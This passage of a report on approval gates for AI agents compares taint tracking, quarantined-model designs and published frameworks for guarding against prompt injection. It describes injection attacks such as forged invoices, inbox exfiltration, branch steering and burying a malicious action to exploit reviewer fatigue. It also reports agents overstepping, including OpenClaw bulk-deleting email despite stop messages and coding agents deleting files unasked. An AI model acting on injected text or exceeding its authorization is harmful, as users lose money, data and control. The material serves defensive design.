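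The order of the steps matters too. If the owner had also asked the assistant to pay the monthly rent, it could have done so without approval before opening the mail. After it opened the mail, the gate would stop the same payment, even though the payment had nothing to do with any email.

Separate rules for each argument of a call avoid some of these requests. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PROVISO* that an invoice may properly supply the amount of a payment, but the recipient has to come from the user. Trident's payment rule accepts an untrusted amount up to a cap, $5,000 in its example, but takes the account number only from the company's own record of suppliers. A fraudulent email could then at most cause an unjustified payment, within the cap, to a supplier already on record. However, the call counts as a trusted action only if whatever decided to make it had not read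 the email.

### Using text without reading it

The Dual LLM pattern solves this by dividing the work between two models. One model, the planner, chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns untrusted text, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the text but has no tools. The harness stores its answer in another variable, still labeled untrusted, so according to *SPA* (2026), an attacker can't use the quarantined model to get untrusted text treated as trusted.

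Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to summarize the top three emails and send the summary to a user on Slack:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the harness stores the emails in variable 1, labeled U.
2. The planner has the quarantined model summarize variable 1. The summary becomes variable 2, also labeled U.
3. The planner sends variable 2 to the user. The decision to send and the recipient are both T, and only the message is U.

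The call passes if the policy requires trust in the recipient but not in the message. An attacker could still spoil the summary, for instance by emptying it, but could not change who receives it.

FIDES hides only what would taint the context, so the planner can still see trusted fields, and it can also open a variable and accept the taint. CaMeL gives its planner less choice. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the policies at every tool call. The planner writes the program before the agent reads any untrusted data, so no email can add a step to it.

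Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and none succeeded once the checks were added. But when the checks blocked calls instead of asking a human about them, the ordinary agent's success rate on banking tasks without an attack fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES, which uses hidden variables and the same kind of checks, completed 52.5% of those tasks. These results are for GPT-4o, and the newer model o1 handled the variables better.

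A trusted action can still be a mistake. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged transactions by amount alone and changed the password without opening the hidden reference lines. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

### When the text decides the next step

Hiding text works for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, such as forwarding three emails, where one fixed sequence of tool calls succeeds whatever the data contain. The request "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the planner can't choose its tools until it has read the list. About a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks are data-dependent, including over 40% of those in banking and messaging.

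Some of these tasks need only a small, fixed choice from the text. To decide whether to create a calendar event, the planner can ask the quarantined model if the emails contain a meeting request and allow only "yes" or "no". The answer is still untrusted, but one bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may accept it. Trident keeps a running total of these bits, and choosing among three suppliers adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A total budget of *b* bits means an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. Even 20 bits allow about a million, and the median run in Trident's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits on answers alone, so most of the protection still has to come from the policies on individual calls.

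Even one bit of untrusted input is dangerous if it can select a harmful option. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. A plan might include closing a cookie notice, and an attacker can disguise a malicious advertisement as that notice. The agent then follows its plan exactly and clicks on the advertisement.

A request like "Do what Jane's email says" lets the email determine the whole task. No policy can always distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's in this case, because the user has said only where to find the instructions. The owner's request to "pay what's due" is less open because it specifies the kind of action.

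In most tasks in Trident's benchmark, untrusted content determines part of the plan. CaMeL, running on GPT-4.1, completed 116 of 1,215 attempts. No attack succeeded, but in 574 attempts the policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker. Trident did better by asking a person about calls outside the task's policy, roughly once per attacked run. Only 6% to 9% of these requests showed the attacker's call, and the rest were about legitimate steps.

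### Exposure or a detector as the trigger

A gate triggered by exposure requires approval for every consequential call from a tainted context. An attacker can't avoid the gate by rewording the text, because the label doesn't depend on the wording. But the gate also produces many requests about harmless calls. In an AgentDojo comparison without attacks, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counted the approvals that agents running on o3-mini needed for the tasks they completed. Asking before every consequential call took an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark. Tracking labels reduced this to 32.4, and hiding text in variables, as FIDES does, reduced it to 18.8. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reduced it further, partly by letting the user endorse a text as trusted.

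Label creep is the spread of labels to more and more of an agent's work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents that share a task. Direct connections between the agents slowed the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, but neither stopped it, even in the best possible layout. The simulation contained no language models, so it shows how labels move under strict rules, but not how often a real agent would have to ask a human.

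Estimating which inputs actually influenced a call can remove some labels. *Sightline* (2026) reports a method that eliminated half of the label creep for one small model but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got through in that test, but a gate that relies on such estimates loses the certainty that justified tracking labels.

With a gate triggered by a detector, the agent asks a human only when the detector finds something suspicious. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices by email each year, two of them forged, and the detector flags 90% of forgeries and 1% of genuine invoices. The owner would get about 12 requests a year instead of 1,000. But if the detector's errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one forgery gets past it (1 − 0.9²), leaving only the model's own judgment to stop the payment.

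The 90% figure is also unlikely to hold, since attackers can revise an email until it passes. Kolluri and colleagues cite experiments by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated one combination of defenses every time and 12 others with similar ease. All of these defenses relied on a model behaving correctly or on recognizing an attack.

An exposure gate fails when a label is wrong. Microsoft's framework treats a tool as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. If that tool is the one that reads email, the context never becomes tainted, and the gate lets every payment through without a warning. Microsoft is considering treating unlabeled tools as untrusted, so that a forgotten label would cause unnecessary approval requests instead.

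## How published frameworks decide when to ask

A gate needs a rule for turning an action's class and a context's label into a decision. Companies, governments and security groups have published several such rules. Most use only the class or only the label, and some depend mainly on a third factor, the damage a mistake would do.

### Chromium's Rule of 2 and the lethal trifecta

Meta's rule for agents, the Agents Rule of Two, takes its form from a rule for browser programmers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* applies to people writing code for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. New code may have at most two of these properties:

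- **Untrustworthy input:** the code reads data that comes from an unverified source or has a complicated format.
- **Unsafe language:** the programmer used a language such as C or C++, where a small mistake can corrupt the computer's memory.
- **High privilege:** the code can do whatever the person using the computer can do.

If code has all three properties, a malicious image file could take over the computer. As of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs. Chrome's security team therefore generally rejects new code that has all three. The programmer can switch to a safer language, move the code into a sandbox with few privileges, or accept data only from a source that the browser can verify cryptographically. Asking the user isn't one of the options, and it would hardly help, since nobody can tell from looking at a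 picture whether its file will corrupt memory.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", made a similar list for agents. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Even an agent whose only external communication is loading images from the web can leak a secret by putting it in an image's address. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether, because a filter that stops 95% of attacks still lets some through. In *Chromium Docs* (2025), he credited Alex Russell with pointing out the resemblance to Chromium's rule, which dates from 2019.

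The trifecta covers only data theft. It doesn't cover the forged printer's invoice, where the attacker gets paid without needing to learn anything.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared on October 31 of that year, names both lists as its inspiration. It describes an agent by three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
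- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with a fresh context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent may not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so the rule does not depend on a detector.

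Meta's main example, Email-Bot, does much the same work as the inbox assistant. It reads new mail from anyone, searches older mail and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Meta describes three ways to stop this, each of which takes away one property:

- Without A, Email-Bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and the attacker's text never enters its context.
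- Without B, it works in a test environment or a similar setting with no sensitive data, so the attack achieves nothing that matters.
- Without C, it reads everything but can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Only the last is practical for the owner of a small firm, because an assistant without A could not read an invoice from a new supplier, and one without B could not do the firm's accounts.

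Meta gives three more examples, and each restricts a different property.

| Agent | Keeps | Restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant that books trips for the public | A and B | C | A person confirms any action, such as a reservation or deposit. The agent opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it composed itself. |
| Research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | A and C | B | The browser runs in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request. |
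| Coding agent that changes a company's production systems | B and C | A | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data, and people review what it blocked by mistake. |

The travel assistant changes state when it makes reservations, but Meta classes it as AB because a person confirms each one. Restricting a property can therefore mean requiring human approval before the agent uses it. Meta's coding agent is meant to work at scale with few interruptions, so its developers control what it reads instead.

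An agent can also move from one configuration to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C and does research on the internet. It then gains access to internal systems (B) and loses the ability to communicate (C) at the same time. By then its context may contain an attacker's instructions, which could make it look up company secrets, but it has no way to send them out. The switch works in only one direction, because if communication were restored later, the attacker's instructions could make the agent send out what it had found.

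Meta doesn't detail how to do this safely, and its short description covers only the communication half of property C. An agent that can no longer communicate may still be able to change records in the internal systems, and an attacker's instructions could make it corrupt or delete them. Under Meta's general principle of breaking the path from A through B to C, the agent must lose its write access as well.

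The inbox assistant could use the same method in a different order. It could start with B and C, pay the rent, and then open the mail. After that it would have A and B, and the owner would have to approve anything that changes state. This amounts to taint tracking with one label for the whole session.

### Objections to the wording

Property C covers any change of state, reversible or not. Once the inbox assistant has read the mail and can see the firm's accounts, a literal reading requires the owner to supervise it whether it is filing a receipt or paying $2,300. The travel example likewise requires the same confirmation for a hotel room with free cancellation as for a nonrefundable deposit.

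An agent without A, however, can take irreversible actions without asking anyone. Meta's coding agent works on production systems, and the rule wouldn't stop it from deleting a database by mistake. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. A developer who relied on the rule alone to decide when an agent should ask would leave those cases uncovered.

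Willison raised a different problem two days after Meta published the rule. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison first praised the rule for adding changes of state to the trifecta, which extended it to harms other than theft. Willison withdrew part of this praise in an update to the post, because Meta's diagram labeled the overlap between untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) "safe", though that pair can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Willison added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

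Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without property B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk" but kept the wording of the three properties.

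Ayzenberg's reply settles the question for payments, because a bank account is a sensitive system. An assistant that can pay from one has B even if it can't see the balance. The research assistant is harder to classify. Its sandbox protects the user's computer and accounts, but not the websites where the agent fills in forms. A malicious page could lead it to file a false complaint about a local business, which it may be unable to withdraw. Whether the agent has B depends on whether the complaint form counts as a sensitive system. Meta gives examples of what is sensitive, such as source code and production settings, but no test for new cases.

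It is also hard to tell when Property A applies. In an annotated copy of Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, a commentator asks how Email-Bot would tell spam from private mail when both arrive in the same inbox. They also doubt that the coding agent's filter would work, since most code changes carry no signature proving who wrote them. Chromium's rule is stricter on this point, because a source counts as trustworthy only with cryptographic proof.

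The same commentator asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own memory. If it doesn't, an agent could start a new session with full autonomy and still pick up an attacker's instruction from its saved notes, as in the case *PerMIT* traced.

Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available, given how thoroughly the attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated the defenses they tested.

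### OpenAI's sources and sinks

OpenAI uses two conditions where Meta uses three, based on a method from software security called source-sink analysis. An attack needs both a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For an agent, the source is often a web page or an email, and the sink might be sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

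OpenAI says it wants no potentially dangerous action, or transmission of potentially sensitive information, to happen silently or without appropriate safeguards. ChatGPT's Safe Url check uses two such safeguards, asking the user and blocking the action. OpenAI also applies this check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits by its research agent. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for a user run in a sandbox, which asks for consent if it detects unexpected communication.

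This approach avoids Meta's difficulty with A and C, because an untrusted source and a dangerous sink are enough for an attack, whatever data the agent holds. It also leaves routine work such as filing a receipt alone, since that is not an obvious sink. But "dangerous" does not mean "irreversible". Changing a password is dangerous in an attacker's hands even if an administrator can change it back. Disclosure is both dangerous and irreversible, so either criterion covers the attacks OpenAI sees most often, which try to get secrets out of a conversation.

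### Google's policy engine

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) bases the decision to ask on the action. It recommends that a system require explicit confirmation for anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing a significant payment or changing security settings. This applies whether or not the agent has read anything untrusted. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, for example by sending a project update to the wrong Mike.

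A policy engine outside the model enforces such rules by acting as an approval gate. The rules can depend on whether the action is irreversible, whether it involves money, and whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. In one example, the engine requires user approval for purchases between $100 and $500 and blocks more expensive ones. In another, an agent that has just processed data from a known suspicious source needs the user's approval to send email outside the organization.

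If the firm's owner adopted the first example unchanged, and it covered bills as well as purchases, the assistant could never pay the printer's $2,300 invoice. Even if the invoice was genuine, the owner would have to pay it by hand. The email rule is much narrower than an exposure gate because it covers only *known* suspicious sources. It works more like a detector, and an attacker can evade it by sending a forged invoice from a new address.

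Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules lack context. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be following the user's request to summarize and send it, or may be leaking data. They therefore add a second layer of models that check for attacks and predict whether a plan will end badly. A high-risk prediction can lead to a review or stricter rules. They consider such models inadequate on their own for irreversible actions, because an attacker can still fool the models.

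### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which updated it in May and June 2026. It advises organizations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in health care
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples
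- unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to approve personally, such as purchases above a certain amount

IMDA leaves untrusted input off this list and considers it earlier, when an organization decides whether a task is suitable for an agent. IMDA calculates risk from impact and likelihood. Whether the agent's actions are reversible affects the impact, and access to untrusted data, such as the open web, affects the likelihood. Of these two factors, only irreversibility is a reason to hold a particular call. IMDA also recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through the system.

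One case in the framework shows what can go wrong when a company doesn't account for attackers. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Before deploying it, Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
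|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the person who made the request confirms |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | The agent, after an engineer approves |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, new software in production | People only |

None of the three scores depends on who wrote the request. If an attacker uses an employee's account to request a password reset, the attacker is also the one who confirms it. IT staff can set a new password as soon as they notice, but they can't undo whatever the attacker read in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi put password changes in R3, the class just below irreversible, while Dayos calls resets fully reversible. The company audits a sample of these requests every two weeks, which may be too late if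 an account has been stolen.

In another case from the framework, suspicious behavior can also trigger a request for approval. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands. A user can permanently approve a command, such as one that downloads a documentation page. If a later version of that command also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. This catches a harmful command that resembles an approved one if the monitoring detects the difference.

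### Cybersecurity agencies and OWASP

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on May 1, 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved. The guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that an attacker could put malicious prompts in phishing emails to make an email-monitoring agent, like the inbox assistant, download malware.

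But the joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends human approval for actions "where the cost of error is high", according to Cybersecurity Dive, which lists system resets, network egress (data leaving the organization's network) and the deletion of critical records as examples. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, describes the same recommendation as human oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions". These descriptions overlap but aren't equivalent. A thank-you note emailed to a supplier is irreversible and counts as network egress, but a mistake in it would do almost no harm. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate used a third wording, recommending approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

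CyberScoop reports that the joint guidance makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need approval. This is consistent with the argument for keeping the approval check outside the model.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, similarly recommends in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that a human confirm high-impact or destructive actions, such as deleting, transferring and publishing. It also advises developers to treat all natural-language input as untrusted. If a system applied that advice literally, it would treat every agent as exposed to untrusted input from the user's first request. Exposure would then be the same for every action, so the decision to ask would depend only on the action's impact.

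### Rules that use neither trigger

Anthropic lets users choose which actions need approval, so a careful owner might require it for every payment and a careless one for none. For tasks with dozens of steps, its coding product, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, instead of answering many small requests. But if the owner approves a plan to "pay the invoices in this morning's mail" before the assistant opens the mail, the plan can't yet show the account numbers. The owner has then approved only a type of payment, and an attacker may still supply the details.

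Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates human oversight of high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safety of certain products, so an assistant that files mail and pays invoices usually wouldn't qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

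Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve actions in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Still, a person can't reverse a payment that has settled, so effective oversight of irreversible actions may in practice require approval beforehand. Prompt injection falls under Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities.

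These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The frameworks by trigger

Few of the frameworks fit a simple category exactly. The table groups them by the fact that most affects whether the agent asks, and lists how each framework differs from its category.

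| Trigger | Framework | Departure from the pure form |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility alone | IMDA | Also asks about high-stakes and unusual actions |
| | Joint guidance of the six agencies | Uses the cost of an error |
| | OWASP | Uses impact and destructiveness |
| Exposure alone | Meta | Also requires access to something sensitive |
| | Microsoft's Agent Framework | Lets some messages through if they reveal nothing new to the recipient |
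| Both together | OpenAI | Uses danger, and may block instead of asking |
| Either | Díaz and colleagues | Exposure counts only where a policy includes it |
| Neither | Anthropic | The user chooses |
| | Article 14 | The system's purpose decides |

The pure form of "exposure alone" still ignores calls that only read data. Otherwise the assistant would need approval to open its second email.

### Six actions, four triggers

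Suppose the owner asks the inbox assistant to tidy a folder, pay the rent and then deal with the morning's mail. The assistant proposes six actions, two before it opens the mail and four afterwards. One of those four is to create a mail filter that archives the bank's alerts, so the owner is unlikely to see them.

| Action | Irreversibility alone | Exposure alone | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
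| Before the mail: rename a folder | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Before the mail: pay the rent to the landlord's usual account | Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| After the mail: file the printer's receipt | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| After the mail: create the filter for bank alerts | Allow | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| After the mail: send the printer "Thanks, received" | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
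| After the mail: pay $2,300 to the account in the email | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Requests to the owner | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

All four triggers stop the dangerous payment and the thank-you note, and all four let the assistant rename the folder. The approval request for the note is the least useful of the day. The triggers' results differ for the rent, the receipt and the filter.

The rent payment is irreversible, but no outsider has had a chance to influence it. Asking the owner before paying would protect them only from the assistant's own mistakes, such as paying twice. A stranger's email may have influenced where the receipt goes, but moving it back takes a minute.

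The filter gets the same treatment as the receipt, although it could do far more harm. An attacker who plans to take money from the firm could use it to hide the bank's warnings from the owner. The filter is reversible because the owner can delete it in seconds and find the alerts in the archive, but only an owner who knows about it will do so. A gate based on irreversibility lets it through, as does one that requires both conditions. IMDA's checkpoint for unusual behavior might catch it if the assistant had never created a filter before.

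The published frameworks would sometimes give different answers from the table. Under Meta's rule, the result depends on how one reads property A, which covers what an agent *can* process in a session. The assistant can read strangers' mail from the start, so the rule, read literally, requires supervision for all six actions, including the folder action. If the assistant instead switches configuration when it opens the mail, Meta's rule gives the same answers as "exposure alone".

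The frameworks also differ on the thank-you note. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. The note should not trigger OpenAI's Safe Url, because it passes on nothing the assistant learned. Díaz and colleagues reserve confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, but their examples are all much more consequential than a two-word email. A designer guided by those examples would send the note without confirmation, even though the word "irreversible" taken literally would require it.

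## Why combine irreversibility with exposure

In the example of six actions, the trigger that requires both conditions interrupted the owner least, with two requests. The argument for that trigger runs as follows:

1. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the text can steer any of its later actions.
2. Detectors can't reliably find the text that does so.
3. If an action is reversible, someone can repair the harm afterwards.
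4. Reviewers have limited attention, and every request uses some of it.
5. An agent should therefore ask before an irreversible action that follows exposure, and otherwise act alone.

The claims about steering and detection explain why the trigger is exposure rather than a detected attack. The claims about repair and attention explain why an exposed agent shouldn't ask about everything it does. All four claims hold only with qualifications, and they aren't enough to support the words "otherwise act alone".

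### Can untrusted text steer any later action?

Attackers can often steer the simplest agents by planting instructions in what they read. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran two small open-weights models as agents on 13 tasks and planted instructions in the agents' files and emails. With no defense, Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the tool call the attacker wanted in 67% of 156 runs, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B did so in 86%. When there was no attack, the larger model completed 99% of the tasks and the smaller one 50%. Both are far weaker than current commercial models, so we can't infer much about those models from these results.

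Untrusted text in a session is not enough reason to ask for approval if the agent's planner never sees that text. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents in which one fixed sequence of calls completes each task, the agent Prudentia from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* needed no approvals because it kept strangers' text in variables hidden from the planner. This protection assumes that the labels marking text as untrusted are correct and that the planner and tools are not compromised. An approval gate for such an agent should check what the planner has read, since a gate triggered by any untrusted text in the session would ask needlessly.

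An agent can also ask less often by having the user endorse what it reads. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. An agent that reads the email without endorsement must ask ten times, while one that first gets the user to endorse it asks once. But if an attacker has added a line to such an email and the user overlooks it, the agent will trust that line as much as the rest, and nobody will review what it does next.

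### How unreliable is detection?

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested defenses that work on the text itself. A warning in the prompt barely helped the smaller model, which still proposed the attacker's call in 65% of runs, and lowered the larger model's rate to 55%. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector reduced the rates to 12% and 0%.

No attack succeeded in 156 runs. This is a good result, and it contradicts the assumption in the same researchers' simulation that such defenses always weaken under repeated attack. The defense also did better than their strictest fixed policy, software that permits only the calls a task needs. That policy let through 7.7% of attacks on the larger model, all on a single task in which the attacker got the agent to put false information in a report it was allowed to write.

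However, the attacks came from a fixed set, and nobody revised them to get past the detector. Against the smaller model, an attacker who picked the best kind of attack and tried ten times would have succeeded an estimated 38% of the time. The policy's failures were also easier to foresee, because its designers can list what it permits. A detector is still worth having, but its score against old attacks is a poor reason to make it the only check on an irreversible action.

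### Can someone repair reversible harm?

An undo command restores an earlier state, which may no longer be what anyone wants. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had a second writer change a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, the merge software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

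A database test had the same problem. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and deleting the table erased the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Someone also has to notice the harm before it can be repaired, and the filter that hides the bank's alerts could go unnoticed. An agent that acts without asking should therefore at least report what it changed before anyone builds on the change. Reading a daily list of changes also takes the owner some time, but the agent can keep working in the meantime.

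### What happens when reviewers get too many requests?

A gate that asked about everything would be safest if the human reviewer had unlimited attention. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modeled a reviewer who gets tired, catching every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests. Each request beyond that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. An AI model scored each action's risk, and the gate sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that ran, either because the gate allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

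| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that ran at the best share | When the gate asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among routine ones. Suppose the reviewer starts to tire after 25 requests, and the gate sends them 88% of routine actions. Fifty routine actions then produce 44 requests, so the malicious action is the 45th. At 20 requests past the point where fatigue begins, the reviewer misses it 40% of the time. If the gate sends only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 of them before the reviewer starts to tire.

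Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the experiment can't show that real reviewers get worse at this rate, or what the best share is for them. It does show that asking reviewers more often can make a system less safe if their attention declines at all steeply. The best shares, 64% and 72%, are also high, partly because Turan chose difficult actions. With shares this high, scarce attention is a reason to drop the least useful requests but doesn't by itself justify asking rarely.

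### Mistakes without an attacker

"Otherwise act alone" is safe only if an agent that has read nothing untrusted rarely takes irreversible actions its user didn't want. The most widely read story of an agent's mistake in 2026 is relevant here, but less directly than it seems.

In February 23 posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, recalled asking the agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context, so the harness compacted the context, replacing earlier text with a shorter version. Yue said this compaction lost her instruction.

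The agent then began deleting messages in bulk. In a comment in one of its commands, it described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 and not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent four messages from her phone, from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She ran to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views by early March.

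No attacker was involved, but the agent was exposed because the inbox was full of other people's mail. A gate triggered by exposure would have held the first deletion. The combined rule might have let it through. The commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so a classifier could reasonably have called each deletion reversible. A better gate for this case would also have counted the deletions, because finding the important messages among hundreds is hard even if each one is easy to restore.

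Yue's instruction failed because it was only text in the context. A gate in the harness would have survived the compaction. Afterwards, OpenClaw wrote to Yue that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to get explicit approval, which again leaves the model to decide whether to ask.

A systematic study supports the same conclusion. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies what the user asked for and which actions go beyond it. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. In one run, the agent found the right fix but also posted the user's sensitive code to the forum without authorization.

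The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents did something unauthorized in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Overall, it was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%).

The 19.2% covers runs with and without an attacker, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious instruction or a forged authorization. A better measure of how agents behave without an attacker comes from 87 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the pressure on the agent is malicious or ordinary, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. The agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under attack. Ordinary pressure alone was therefore enough to cause unauthorized actions, though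 the attacks were simple, and a determined attacker might well push the rate under attack above the ordinary one.

Neither figure estimates how often agents go wrong in normal use, because Zhang and colleagues built each task around a known cause of trouble. More than a third of the unauthorized actions came from tasks where the action had no direct consequence for safety or privacy, such as reacting to one's own post.

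Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, effort and subject area, but differences between the tasks may still explain some of it. An AI model played the user, with instructions to refuse anything unauthorized, so the comparison doesn't account for reviewers who get tired or careless.

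Checking for exposure will often catch such mistakes by accident. An agent that has just read a forum is exposed, so the combined rule would have held the post with the sensitive code. Coding agents that work only on their user's own files are a harder case. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested them on harmless requests and found that they sometimes deleted unrelated files or wiped an old backup of credentials. In the paired tests, Claude Code went too far 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't state what it was allowed to do, and never when the prompt did.

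Wiping the backup is irreversible if it is the only copy, but an agent might do this with no stranger's text in its context. The combined rule would then let it go ahead. A fixed policy can stop such calls whatever caused them. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests without an attack, the smaller Qwen model made unauthorized calls in 40% of runs, and none got past the strictest policy. The larger model made none even without a policy.

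### A threshold for asking

The combined rule treats reversibility and exposure as yes-or-no questions. A rule that compares the expected results of asking and of acting without asking allows for degrees of both. It also accounts for mistakes that no attacker caused.

Let *p* be the probability that the user doesn't want the proposed action, whether because of an attack, a misunderstanding or a plain error. If an unwanted action runs, it causes a loss *L*, of which the user can recover a share *r*. A wanted action is worth *V*. When the agent acts without asking, the expected result is

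(1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Asking costs *c*, mainly the reviewer's time. The reviewer refuses an unwanted action with probability *h*, the catch rate, and a wanted one with probability *f*, the false refusal rate. The expected result of asking is then

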